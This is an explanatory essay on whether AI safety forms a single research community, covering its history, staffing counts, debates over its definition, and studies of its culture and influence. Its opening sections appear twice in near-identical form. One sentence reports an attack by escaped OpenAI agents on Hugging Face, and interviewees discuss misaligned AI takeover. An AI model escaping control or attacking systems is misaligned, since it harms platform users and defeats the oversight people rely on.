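# Is AI safety a single research community, and how is its influence assessed?

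## Who works on AI safety, and what "one community" and "influence" can mean

AI safety is research and advocacy that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Much of it concerns catastrophes, especially the possibility that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves, though researchers dispute whether that emphasis belongs in the definition. People do this work at universities, AI companies, nonprofits, government institutes and foundations. Some observers see them as a single community with a shared outlook and shared funding, while others see several groups that share a label. The disagreement matters politically because critics on the left and on the right accuse the field, or its funders, of seeking influence over how companies build AI and how governments regulate it.

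### How the field grew

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Since the 2000s, he has warned that superintelligent AI, which would outperform people at practically everything, could wipe out humanity. His essays drew readers who argued with him and with one another on blogs and forums. Philosophers studied the same risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was open from 2005 to 2024. Its director, Nick Bostrom, brought the risk to a wide audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

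Machine-learning researchers mostly came later. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five co-authors published a list of concrete technical problems in AI safety. It dealt with unintended, harmful behaviour in the kinds of systems engineers were already building, and gave the field an early technical agenda. Around the same time, people worried about safety began founding AI companies. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI in 2015 with a promise to benefit humanity. Amodei later joined OpenAI, then left to co-found Anthropic in 2021 as a more safety-focused rival. Both are now frontier labs, companies that train the most capable models, so some people in the field work for the companies whose products they worry about.

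Many of AI safety's early donors and researchers came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. AFP's reporters trace its roots to a 1972 argument by the philosopher Peter Singer, in an explainer that The Standard carried in October 2026. Singer reasoned that if it is right to ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, it is right to give up more than that to save lives abroad, since distance should not matter. Two finance professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, and in 2009 the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched a pledge to give away a tenth of one's income. The movement's main causes today are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risk.

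Three more terms come up constantly alongside EA:

- Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A disaster could kill many millions of people and still fall short of it.
- Longtermism is the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in what people do now. Far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so a longtermist can rank a small cut in the chance of extinction above a large benefit to the living.
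- Rationalism, in this setting, has little to do with Descartes. It is the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, with a taste for explicit probabilities and a conviction that preventing extinction should come near the top of anyone's list. It overlaps heavily with EA in members and ideas.

None of these is the same thing as AI safety. Many effective altruists work on malaria or chicken welfare, and a safety researcher need not be an effective altruist. Journalists have trouble sorting people into these groups. Texas Public Radio's guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), has separate entries for "safetyists", who do the research and campaign for regulation, and effective altruists, who generally fund it. It lists Yudkowsky under effective altruism, though he is a researcher and campaigner, and AFP's reporters link him to rationalism. The guide describes Amodei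 as close to EA, but according to AFP, he says he is not part of it.

Governments entered the field in 2023, when Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute (both have since dropped "safety" from their names). That November, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which led to a recurring international report on the state of the evidence. More than 100 experts wrote the second edition, published in February 2026, which covers jobs, human autonomy and the environment as well as malfunctions and malicious use (Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026).

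### How many people, and who counts

Around September 2025, organisations with a recognisable AI safety programme had roughly 1,100 people working full-time on the subject, about 600 in technical research and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The equivalent total for 2022 was about 400. These numbers are rough because they rest on a list of organisations and a guess at how many staff at each work on safety. They leave out many Chinese groups, as well as researchers who work on safety problems in ordinary computer science departments without calling their work AI safety.

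The newest count of safety staff with a traceable origin covers only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. For *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, published in Mint in March 2026, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at the four companies. Glass.ai found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, a little over 3%, including 119 at Anthropic. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low but declined to supply better ones.

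Glass.ai's figure of 119 is about three times the 2025 tally's count of roughly 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic. Hiring may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from Glass.ai's broader definition, which included people who keep models secure, people who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, bug bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts. Anthropic's objection implies an even broader definition, because the company says that safety work is part of what all its key teams do.

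MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, commissioned a census of the whole field in spring 2026. The contractor who gathered the data published informal notes, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), before any formal report, and they are mostly about why counting is hard. For example, Non-Trivial, an incubator for young researchers, puts perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort into AI risk and the rest into areas such as climate and global health, so it is unclear how many of its staff to count. The contractor also kept finding the same people at different organisations. One man held senior positions at four, so adding up each organisation's staff would count him four times.

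Any figure also goes out of date quickly. Research fellowships expected to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the previous year's tally of the whole field. Resolution, an organisation that did not exist in 2025, had raised $160 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and had nearly 30 staff by August 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

### Harding and Kirk-Giannini on where the boundary lies

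In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini start from a definition they call the Safety Conception: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect that many safety researchers would agree with this if asked, but they claim that the field's members often talk and act as if it were false.

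They make this point with a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger between a group's *manifest* concept, which its members believe they are using, and its *operative* concept, which determines which cases they include. The two can differ. Research on algorithmic bias, invasions of privacy, misinformation or the concentration of corporate power is plainly AI safety research on the Safety Conception, but people in the field often treat it as marginal or as another field's responsibility.

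Harding and Kirk-Giannini find two narrower concepts of AI safety in use. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. As evidence that people use this concept, they cite the field's own texts. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work, said they created it because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. (A misaligned system has goals that conflict with those of its makers or of people generally.) A much-cited 2021 agenda by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined the field as making machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The Wikipedia article on AI safety also starts with a broad definition but then narrows it to existential risk. The other concept, the Engineering Conception, treats AI safety as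 a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies and manages hazards in systems such as aircraft and power plants. It would exclude much work that everyone regards as central, such as Bostrom's philosophical arguments about why an intelligent agent might seek resources.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then argue that the field should adopt the broad definition. One reason is that the narrow definition, which admits only research on future catastrophe, divides work that belongs together. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on present-day models, and its methods are the same however large the eventual harm is. A language model produces hate speech for the same reason it produces bomb-making instructions, namely what was in its training text. The other reason is practical, since a funder or government committee that uses the narrow definition will exclude some effective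 ways to reduce harm, and some experts, before considering their merits. A broad definition could leave work on catastrophes short of funding, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that such work would lose only its automatic priority and would still be funded wherever it could show that it prevents the most harm. They want shared conferences, funders who do not ask applicants to mention existential risk, and an end to separate "ethics" and "safety" teams at AI companies.

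The descriptive half of the paper seems stronger to me than a skeptic might expect, but it rests on quotations from prominent texts.

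## Who works on AI safety, and what "one community" and "influence" can mean

AI safety is research and advocacy that aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Much of it concerns catastrophes, especially the possibility that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves, though researchers dispute whether that emphasis belongs in the definition. The people in the field work at universities, AI companies, nonprofits, government institutes and foundations. Some observers treat them as a single community with a shared outlook and shared funding, while others see several groups that happen to share a label. The disagreement matters politically because critics with differing political views accuse the field, or its funders, of seeking influence over how companies build AI and how governments regulate it.

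### How the field grew

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI, which would outperform people at practically everything, could wipe out humanity. His essays drew readers who argued with him and with one another on blogs and forums. Philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was open from 2005 to 2024, studied the same possibility. Its director, Nick Bostrom, brought the idea to a wide audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

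Machine-learning researchers mostly came later. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five co-authors published a list of concrete technical problems in AI safety. The problems concerned unintended, harmful behaviour in the kinds of systems engineers were already building, and the list became an early technical agenda for the field. Around the same time, people worried about safety began founding AI companies. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI in 2015 with a promise to benefit humanity, and Amodei left it to co-found Anthropic in 2021 as a more safety-focused rival. Both are now frontier labs, companies that train the most capable models, so part of the field works at the companies whose products it is worried about.

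Many early AI safety donors and researchers came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. AFP, in an explainer carried by The Standard in October 2026, traces the movement's roots to a 1972 argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer reasoned that if it is right to ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, it is right to give up more than that to save lives abroad, since distance should not matter. In 2007, two finance professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2009, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched a group whose members give at least a tenth of their income to fight global poverty. The movement's main causes today are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risk.

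Three more terms come up constantly alongside EA:

- Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A disaster could kill many millions of people and still fall short of it.
- Longtermism is the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in what people do now. Far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so a longtermist can rank a small cut in the chance of extinction above a large benefit to the living.
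- Rationalism, in this setting, has little to do with Descartes. It is the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, with a taste for explicit probabilities and a conviction that preventing extinction should be a top priority. It overlaps heavily with EA in members and ideas.

None of these is the same thing as AI safety. Plenty of effective altruists work on malaria or factory farming, and a safety researcher need not be an effective altruist. Journalists have trouble sorting people into these camps. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the factions, has separate entries for "safetyists", who do the research and campaign for regulation, and effective altruists, who generally fund it. The guide lists Yudkowsky under effective altruism, although he is a researcher and campaigner, while the explainer in The Standard connects him to rationalism.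 The guide also places Amodei close to effective altruism, though he says he is not part of it.

Governments became seriously involved in 2023. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute (both have since dropped "safety" from their names), and that November Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit led to a recurring international report on the evidence. More than 100 experts produced the second edition, published in February 2026. It covers jobs, human autonomy and the environment as well as malfunctions and malicious use, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

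### How many people, and who counts

Around September 2025, organisations with a recognisable AI safety programme had roughly 1,100 people working full-time on the subject, about 600 in technical research and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The equivalent total for 2022 was about 400. These numbers are rough because they are based on a list of organisations and a guess at the number of relevant staff in each. They exclude people in ordinary computer science departments who work on safety problems without calling it AI safety, and they also miss many Chinese groups.

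The most recent count with a traceable source covers only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (March 2026), a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at the four companies. Glass.ai found 373 people among more than 11,000 employees, a little over 3%. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but declined to supply better ones.

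The September 2025 figures include only about 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic. Hiring may explain some of the gap between 40 and 119, but much of it is probably due to different definitions. Glass.ai also counted people who keep models secure, people who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, bug bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts. Anthropic's definition would be broader still, because the company says that safety work is part of what all its key teams do.

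In spring 2026, MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, commissioned a census of the whole field. Before any formal report, the contractor who gathered the data published informal notes, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), much of which explains why counting is hard. Non-Trivial, an incubator for young researchers, puts perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort into AI risk and the rest into areas like climate and global health, so it is unclear how many of its staff to count. The contractor also kept finding the same names. One man held senior positions at four organisations, so adding up each organisation's staff would count him four times.

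Any figure also goes out of date quickly. Research fellowships were expected to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the 2025 workforce. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that Resolution, a research organisation only a few months old, had raised $160 million and was approaching 30 staff by August 2026.

### Where the boundary lies

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from what they call the Safety Conception: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect that many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but they claim that the field's members often talk and act as if it were false.

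They borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's *manifest* concept, which its members believe they are using, and its *operative* concept, which determines which cases they include in practice. On the Safety Conception, research on algorithmic bias, breaches of privacy, misinformation or the concentration of private power is plainly AI safety research, but people in the field often treat such work as marginal or as belonging to another field.

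Harding and Kirk-Giannini find two narrower concepts in use. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. As evidence that this conception is in use, they cite the field's own texts. The welcome page of the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work, justifies the site by the danger that powerful misaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with human interests) poses to civilisation. Hendrycks and colleagues, in an influential 2021 agenda, defined safety research as making machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The Wikipedia article on AI safety also opens with a broad definition and then narrows towards existential risk. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies and manages hazards in engineered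 systems. It would exclude much work that most people regard as central, such as Bostrom's philosophical arguments about why an intelligent agent might accumulate resources.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then argue that the field should adopt the broad definition in earnest. They say it better explains the field's work, since most technical safety research consists of experiments on present-day models, and the methods are the same whether the harm in view is large or small. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. They also argue that funders and governments that use a narrow definition will exclude some experts and some effective ways to reduce harm without considering their merits. Their reply to the worry that a broad field would deprive work on catastrophes of resources is that such work would lose only its automatic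 priority, and would still come first wherever it had the most merit. They want shared conferences, funders who do not require applicants to mention existential risk, and an end to separate "ethics" and "safety" teams at AI companies.

Quotations from prominent texts are good evidence that the narrow usage exists and that influential people adopted it, but not of how many working researchers share it. The practical argument also has a weakness. It compares a field that ranks projects purely by expected harm reduction with fields that add some restriction, so the unrestricted field wins almost by definition. In practice, a broad definition does not make funders good at ranking projects, and a narrow field might do little damage if a neighbouring one, such as AI ethics, covered what it left out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take it as clear that AI safety is a recognisably cohesive community of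 researchers and argue only about its limits, so their paper is not evidence that the community is cohesive.

Whether AI safety is a single community still depends heavily on where one draws its boundary. At the three main machine-learning conferences, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, based on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had an identifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The 2026 count is a lower bound because the search missed some links, and nine papers is a very small base for comparison. Still, most of the recent growth appears to come from people outside the field's dedicated institutions. AI safety is a large, loose research area when defined by topic, but its fellowships, forums and grant-makers form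 a much smaller network whose members tend to know one another.

Official usage is also unsettled. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, points out that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as safety matters. By that definition, many AI ethics researchers work on AI safety. A study that recruits subjects through EA groups and rationalist forums will find that they share ties to those communities, but this result reflects how they were recruited and isn't evidence that the field is unified.

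### Four senses of "community"

Even with a fixed boundary, "one community" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

"One community" can mean people who share beliefs and methods, agreeing on what the main danger is and what counts as a good argument about it. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues reported a community of this kind in 2024. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on a small sample of 17 interviews with safety experts, gives a more mixed picture. Many of the experts held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected and concluded that the field is more split than an outsider might infer. Kelsey Piper's field guide in Asterisk also emphasizes strong disagreements among researchers who have worked on the subject for more than a decade. These findings are compatible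 with those of Ahmed and colleagues, because people can agree on how to argue and still reach different conclusions.

People working on AI safety may do joint work, which shows up in co-authored papers, common projects and staff who move between employers. For example, Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before 2022, when she founded METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do without human help. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that in 2026 METR carried out a risk assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and that it worked with another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate an attack by escaped OpenAI agents on the software platform Hugging Face. Collaborators can also have opposed interests, as when an evaluator works with the company it evaluates.

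AI safety researchers may depend on the same funding. One grant-maker, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), dominates philanthropic funding for AI safety in the West. Researchers in China are the clearest case of people outside that system. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* explains that independent safety work there has almost no money, partly because Chinese law places charities under the leadership of the Communist Party and makes independent organisations hard to fund. A graduate student in Beijing may read the same papers as one in Berkeley and run similar experiments, but has no comparable career to go to.

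Or they may act together politically. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that by October 2026 political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections, had become a major force on the safety side of the US midterms. This looks like concerted action, though a few months earlier the community was split on whether a draft federal bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan was good enough, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The bill would have provided for independent audits of frontier developers and a $100 million annual budget for the government's AI testing centre, in return for stopping states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Some advocates thought the limit on states was acceptable to get federal oversight started, and others did not.

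PauseAI, a protest movement that wants to halt frontier development, split in 2026, even though its global and American organisations had nearly identical stated aims. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* noted in September that the separation was acrimonious.

### Four claims about influence

Influence can mean winning a single argument or vote. The more serious accusations concern structural influence, or influence over the rules, money, posts and institutions through which AI develops. In both cases, accusers tend to treat four separate claims as one. Suppose a group of doctors lobbies for a ban on smoking in restaurants, and the ban passes.

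| Claim | Evidence it needs | In the doctors' case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ties exist | Records of jobs, grants, co-authorship, friendship or marriage | They trained together and belong to the same association |
| People coordinated | Messages, shared drafts, meetings, an agreed division of tasks | They agreed on a text and on who would visit which legislator |
| They changed an outcome | A comparison with what would have happened without them | Legislators changed their votes after the visits and gave the doctors' case as the reason |
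| The influence was illegitimate | A stated standard of fair influence, and a breach of it | A maker of nicotine patches secretly paid for the campaign |

Ties do not establish coordination, because people with a common background often act alike without any plan. Doctors who have all read the same studies of lung cancer, for example, will write similar letters to the newspaper. Ties are also nearly unavoidable in a field of a few thousand people. Karnofsky once shared a home with Amodei and is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, another of Anthropic's founders. Such close ties make coordination easier, but they don't show what the three of them agreed to do, if anything. The man listed in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* as holding four senior positions had funded many safety organisations over the years, which explains his roles, since funders often take advisory or leadership positions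 in what they fund. A count of ties means little until it is compared with the number expected in any specialised field of the same size.

Showing that people coordinated does not show that they had an effect. The legislature might have passed the smoking ban anyway, because a neighbouring region had one and voters liked it. The effect that matters is the counterfactual one, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the campaign. Nobody can observe that difference directly, so researchers usually rely on testimony from the people who made the decision, successive drafts of a law, and comparisons with similar places that had no campaign. An effect can also occur without coordination. Thousands of doctors who each advise their own patients may shift public opinion more than any lobbying trip.

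Showing that a group had an effect also doesn't show that it did anything wrong. Doctors who argue openly for a ban and persuade a majority have done what democratic politics allows. A critic who calls their influence illegitimate has to name a standard, such as disclosure of who paid or a rule against deciding matters in which one has a financial stake, and has to hold the tobacco companies to it as well. The charge doesn't depend on whether the influence succeeded, since a secret payment from the patch maker would breach a disclosure standard even if the ban had failed by fifty votes.

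Regulatory capture, a common charge in AI policy, combines the claim about outcomes with the claim about legitimacy. It means that firms have shaped regulation to serve themselves instead of the public, so a critic must show both that the firms changed the rule and that the public was worse off. Showing that a firm profited is not enough, because a smoking ban can enrich companies that make nicotine patches and still save many lives.

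## A 2024 study that found one community with shared beliefs and methods

In April 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang) published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in the online journal First Monday. They argue that several overlapping communities, brought together by effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, have merged into one coherent "AI safety epistemic community". Its members work across the technology industry, academia and policy organisations, and Ahmed and colleagues say this ensures their continuing influence on global debate about AI.

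The 2024 study uses "epistemic community" to mean a community with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The related term "epistemic culture" comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who compared how physicists and molecular biologists decide what to believe. For example, a medical researcher may trust only a randomised trial, while a historian may trust a letter in an archive, and newcomers to each field learn its standard of evidence along with its facts.

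Political scientists usually define an epistemic community more narrowly, as a group of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. This definition would exclude an undergraduate who posts on a forum, who could belong to Ahmed's community. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) uses the standard definition and applies it to AI researchers as a whole, including those who opposed their own managers' decisions. Because the concept can fit groups of very different sizes, showing that it fits one doesn't settle where the boundary of the field lies.

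Ahmed explained how the project began to Justin Hendrix (2024), in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had noticed that people interested in these ideas clustered tightly at AI events but were not mainstream. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, began giving large sums to EA and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund, and Ahmed wanted to see what a close-knit, well-placed group would do with the money. The resulting research question was how social, intellectual and organisational practices develop and maintain the community.

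### Four places where people and ideas enter

Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe the community in depth through a qualitative study of four sites: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They claim that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other at these sites.

Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who wants to know whether AI is ethical. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds forums on how to do the most good, and takes a job building language models at a technology company, while reading safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. Within a few years, the student has found an employer, a reading list and friends through the same community.

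Career advice shows how this selects people. *Building the field of AI safety*, a career profile for potential recruiters and trainers, says that "dedication to the cause is critical", because committed people find it easier to inspire others. This is sensible advice, but it means that the people who introduce newcomers to the field are there partly because of their conviction. An insider's essay, *Why field builders need more skin in the game*, jokingly describes a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which someone who brings in "two other people like me" has doubled their impact. The essay objects that if everyone did this, nobody would be left to do the research. Another problem is that recruiting people "like me" tends to bring in those who already share the recruiter's assumptions.

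People also gain status through forums. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a writer has to earn significant trust from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, the main rationalist forum. Working on alignment for a living is not enough, according to Celia Ford's December 2025 article in Transformer, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

Forecasters estimate when human-level AI will arrive and how likely a catastrophe is. Forecasting favors questions with numerical answers, and it encourages the assumption that human-level AI is a definite event that can be dated. The practice has also spread to Washington. Hendrix recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer asked each person at one of his AI forums there for their probability of doom.

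Forecasting projects also have to decide who counts as an expert, and they may rely on personal networks to do so. In spring 2023, researchers paired 11 people who were worried about AI with 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The worried experts came through referrals from the wider EA community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were generalist forecasters with strong records. However, Open Philanthropy was not simply protecting its assumptions, since it paid for an organised argument with sceptics.

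Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network, is a good example of a question that the field rewards. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it misguided and attributed that enthusiasm to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grant-makers. In a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes, the academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more mundane account of why university researchers join in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." People who join for these reasons take on the research programme but don't necessarily share the beliefs that led someone to fund it.

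**Prizes and grants.** A prize pays outsiders to work on a question the funder has chosen. Ahmed and colleagues' main example of how money helped the community is the FTX Future Fund, which gave grants to organisations, researchers and media projects. They argue that many of these grants strengthened EA and longtermism and extended their influence over how other people think about AI. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used the fund's money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching, and thought of it as "just a grant that I got from somewhere".

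The professors don't fit the thesis well. They show that the money reached well beyond the community, but taking one grant without asking what the funder believes doesn't make someone a member. Prizes don't always reward the funder's view either. In September 2022, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would shift its probability estimates about AI. After the fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023, and one of the winning essays argued that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years. In both contests, the funders set the question and left the answer open, which is roughly what one would expect from a group with shared methods and uncertain conclusions.

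### Could these sites have shown anything else?

Ahmed and colleagues ask how the community develops and maintains itself, which assumes that one exists. They look in places where the EA-linked part of the field gathers, such as forums about existential risk. People on those forums can be expected to share a vocabulary for the subject.

The finding that the sites feed one another is somewhat informative, because Ahmed and colleagues might have found that forum users ignored the forecasters, that prize money went to people who never appeared again, or that each site had its own standard of evidence. But the study can't show how many of the people who work on AI safety belong to the community it describes. A better test would start from a list of safety papers or jobs, drawn up without reference to EA, and count how many of the people behind them use the forums, rely on the forecasts or take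 the grants. The conference counts in the previous section come closer to this, and they show such links for only a minority of recent safety papers. Ahmed also presented a second project, on the working practices of alignment researchers, at a Princeton CITP seminar. It sounds better suited to the question than a study of forums and prizes.

Ahmed and colleagues exclude AI ethics as a parallel community, as most people in both camps would. But on the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, much AI ethics work is AI safety, so what Ahmed and colleagues call "the AI safety epistemic community" would be only part of the field.

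*Whose Safety?* (2026) provides a check that doesn't depend on EA venues, because it samples 2,182 safety papers from academic venues between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 97.1% appeared at machine-learning and language-processing venues, and 72% cover three topics: interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. Their methods are also similar, with 93.8% relying on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of ethics papers. Only about 1% of the safety papers study people, and 0.4% audit a system.

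Scoring models on benchmarks looks like a shared way of producing knowledge, which supports Ahmed and colleagues on a point where their own sample is weak. But machine-learning researchers in general work this way, including those who have never heard of longtermism. The shared method probably comes at least as much from computer science departments as from effective altruism, and it is consistent with a looser group in which many people share methods but only some share the moral outlook.

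Wang suggests that AI safety may also appear unified because it is a boundary object, something that lets different groups cooperate on a loose common understanding while each means something different by it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put civil rights, job losses, biosecurity and the monitoring of foreign actors' model training under the heading of safety. The people who worked on the order cooperated under that term, but this is not evidence that they shared an epistemic culture. Wang accepts Ahmed and colleagues' account of the group focused on existential risk, but treats that group as one of several with a claim on the term.

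Ahmed and colleagues say that Bankman-Fried's money helped to bring these ideas into the mainstream in 2022, and that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic then turned to the community for solutions. The effect of the money is hard to isolate because FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and much of the political attention came in 2023, when the fund no longer existed. ChatGPT is probably the stronger explanation for that attention, but the fund may still have mattered by ensuring that organisations with ready answers existed when politicians began to ask.

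In the podcast, Ahmed went further and said that future work should persuade people who think the community is "not that coordinated" that it is. The 2024 study gives little support for this, because its evidence of a common culture offers another explanation for similar behaviour, which makes that behaviour weaker evidence of coordination. More specifically, Ahmed said that she and colleagues had seen people on forums suggest leaving out or playing down a project's link to EA. That would breach ordinary standards of openness about who is behind a project, but she gave no examples that would show how common it was.

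The study appeared in First Monday's 2024 special issue, *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power in AI that were struggling to get published. Earlier reviewers had often found such papers too negative about the AI community or too ready to generalise about people. The contributors then reviewed one another's work, in what Metcalf called a supportive process. The editors had a real grievance if reviewers were rejecting papers simply for being critical. But overgeneralising is the objection that a study like Ahmed and colleagues' most needs to answer, and fellow critics are less likely to press it.

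### Seventeen experts who disagreed

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 safety experts for FAR AI, a research nonprofit. The results, *Big Picture AI Safety*, give a view of the field from people inside it, and the experts split on fundamentals:

| View | Respondents who held it | Respondents who rejected it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first human-level AI will be roughly a scaled-up language model | 7 | 4 |
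| A takeover by misaligned AI is a plausible route to catastrophe | 7 | 2 |
| Regulation is an important way to prevent disaster | 7 | 2 |
| Mechanistic interpretability is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development is a mistake | 3 | 1 |

The rows don't add up to 17 because McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone, so the numbers are minimums.

Some of these disagreements would lead people to fund different research and vote for different laws. Alex Turner argued that language models have turned out to be good at understanding what people mean, which weakens the old fear of a machine that takes every request too literally. Turner thought an AI might take over the world because a human asked it to, but not because its own intentions had gone wrong. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and worried more about extreme inequality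 becoming permanent, which Belrose put at around 5%. Belrose therefore wanted more open-source AI to keep elites from controlling it, while another respondent considered misuse of open-source models an existential threat. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems unable to follow social and legal rules would destroy trust in banks and courts.

Nine of the 17 also thought the field had relied too much on long abstract arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. This finding is more relevant because it concerns method, and Ahmed and colleagues claim shared values and methods, not shared conclusions. Turner complained of loose analogies and untested chains of reasoning. Evan Hubinger defended the earlier theoretical work, saying that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time, but agreed that the best work now is empirical.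 So by 2024 at least part of the field was arguing about its methods and had already begun to change them.

Critics and defenders were still arguing about the same books, which is a sign of a community. Four respondents said that too many people in the field defer to a handful of thinkers. Eric Drexler, who has written about advanced technology since the 1980s, similarly complains that researchers assume any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal, with a single viewpoint and a drive to survive. He says this assumption "approaches dogma". His objection is evidence that the assumption is widespread, and also that a well-known figure can reject it in public.

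The interviews also have sampling problems, which bias the results in opposite directions. McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which would exaggerate disagreement. But everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, which leaves out the deepest disagreement. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several respondents criticised it. McLean also asked about "the AI safety community" and its mistakes, and so assumed that a community exists, much as Ahmed and colleagues did in their research question. McLean describes the results as a personal interpretation of loosely structured conversations. The interviews show that the field's senior people don't all share one picture of the danger, but there were too few to show how common each view is.

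### The distance from academic publishing

Like Ahmed and colleagues, eight of McLean's 17 experts thought the field was too insular, and two of those eight specifically wanted more contact with academia. They complained that much safety research appeared only on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where it got less peer review and did not draw on the talent in ordinary machine-learning departments.

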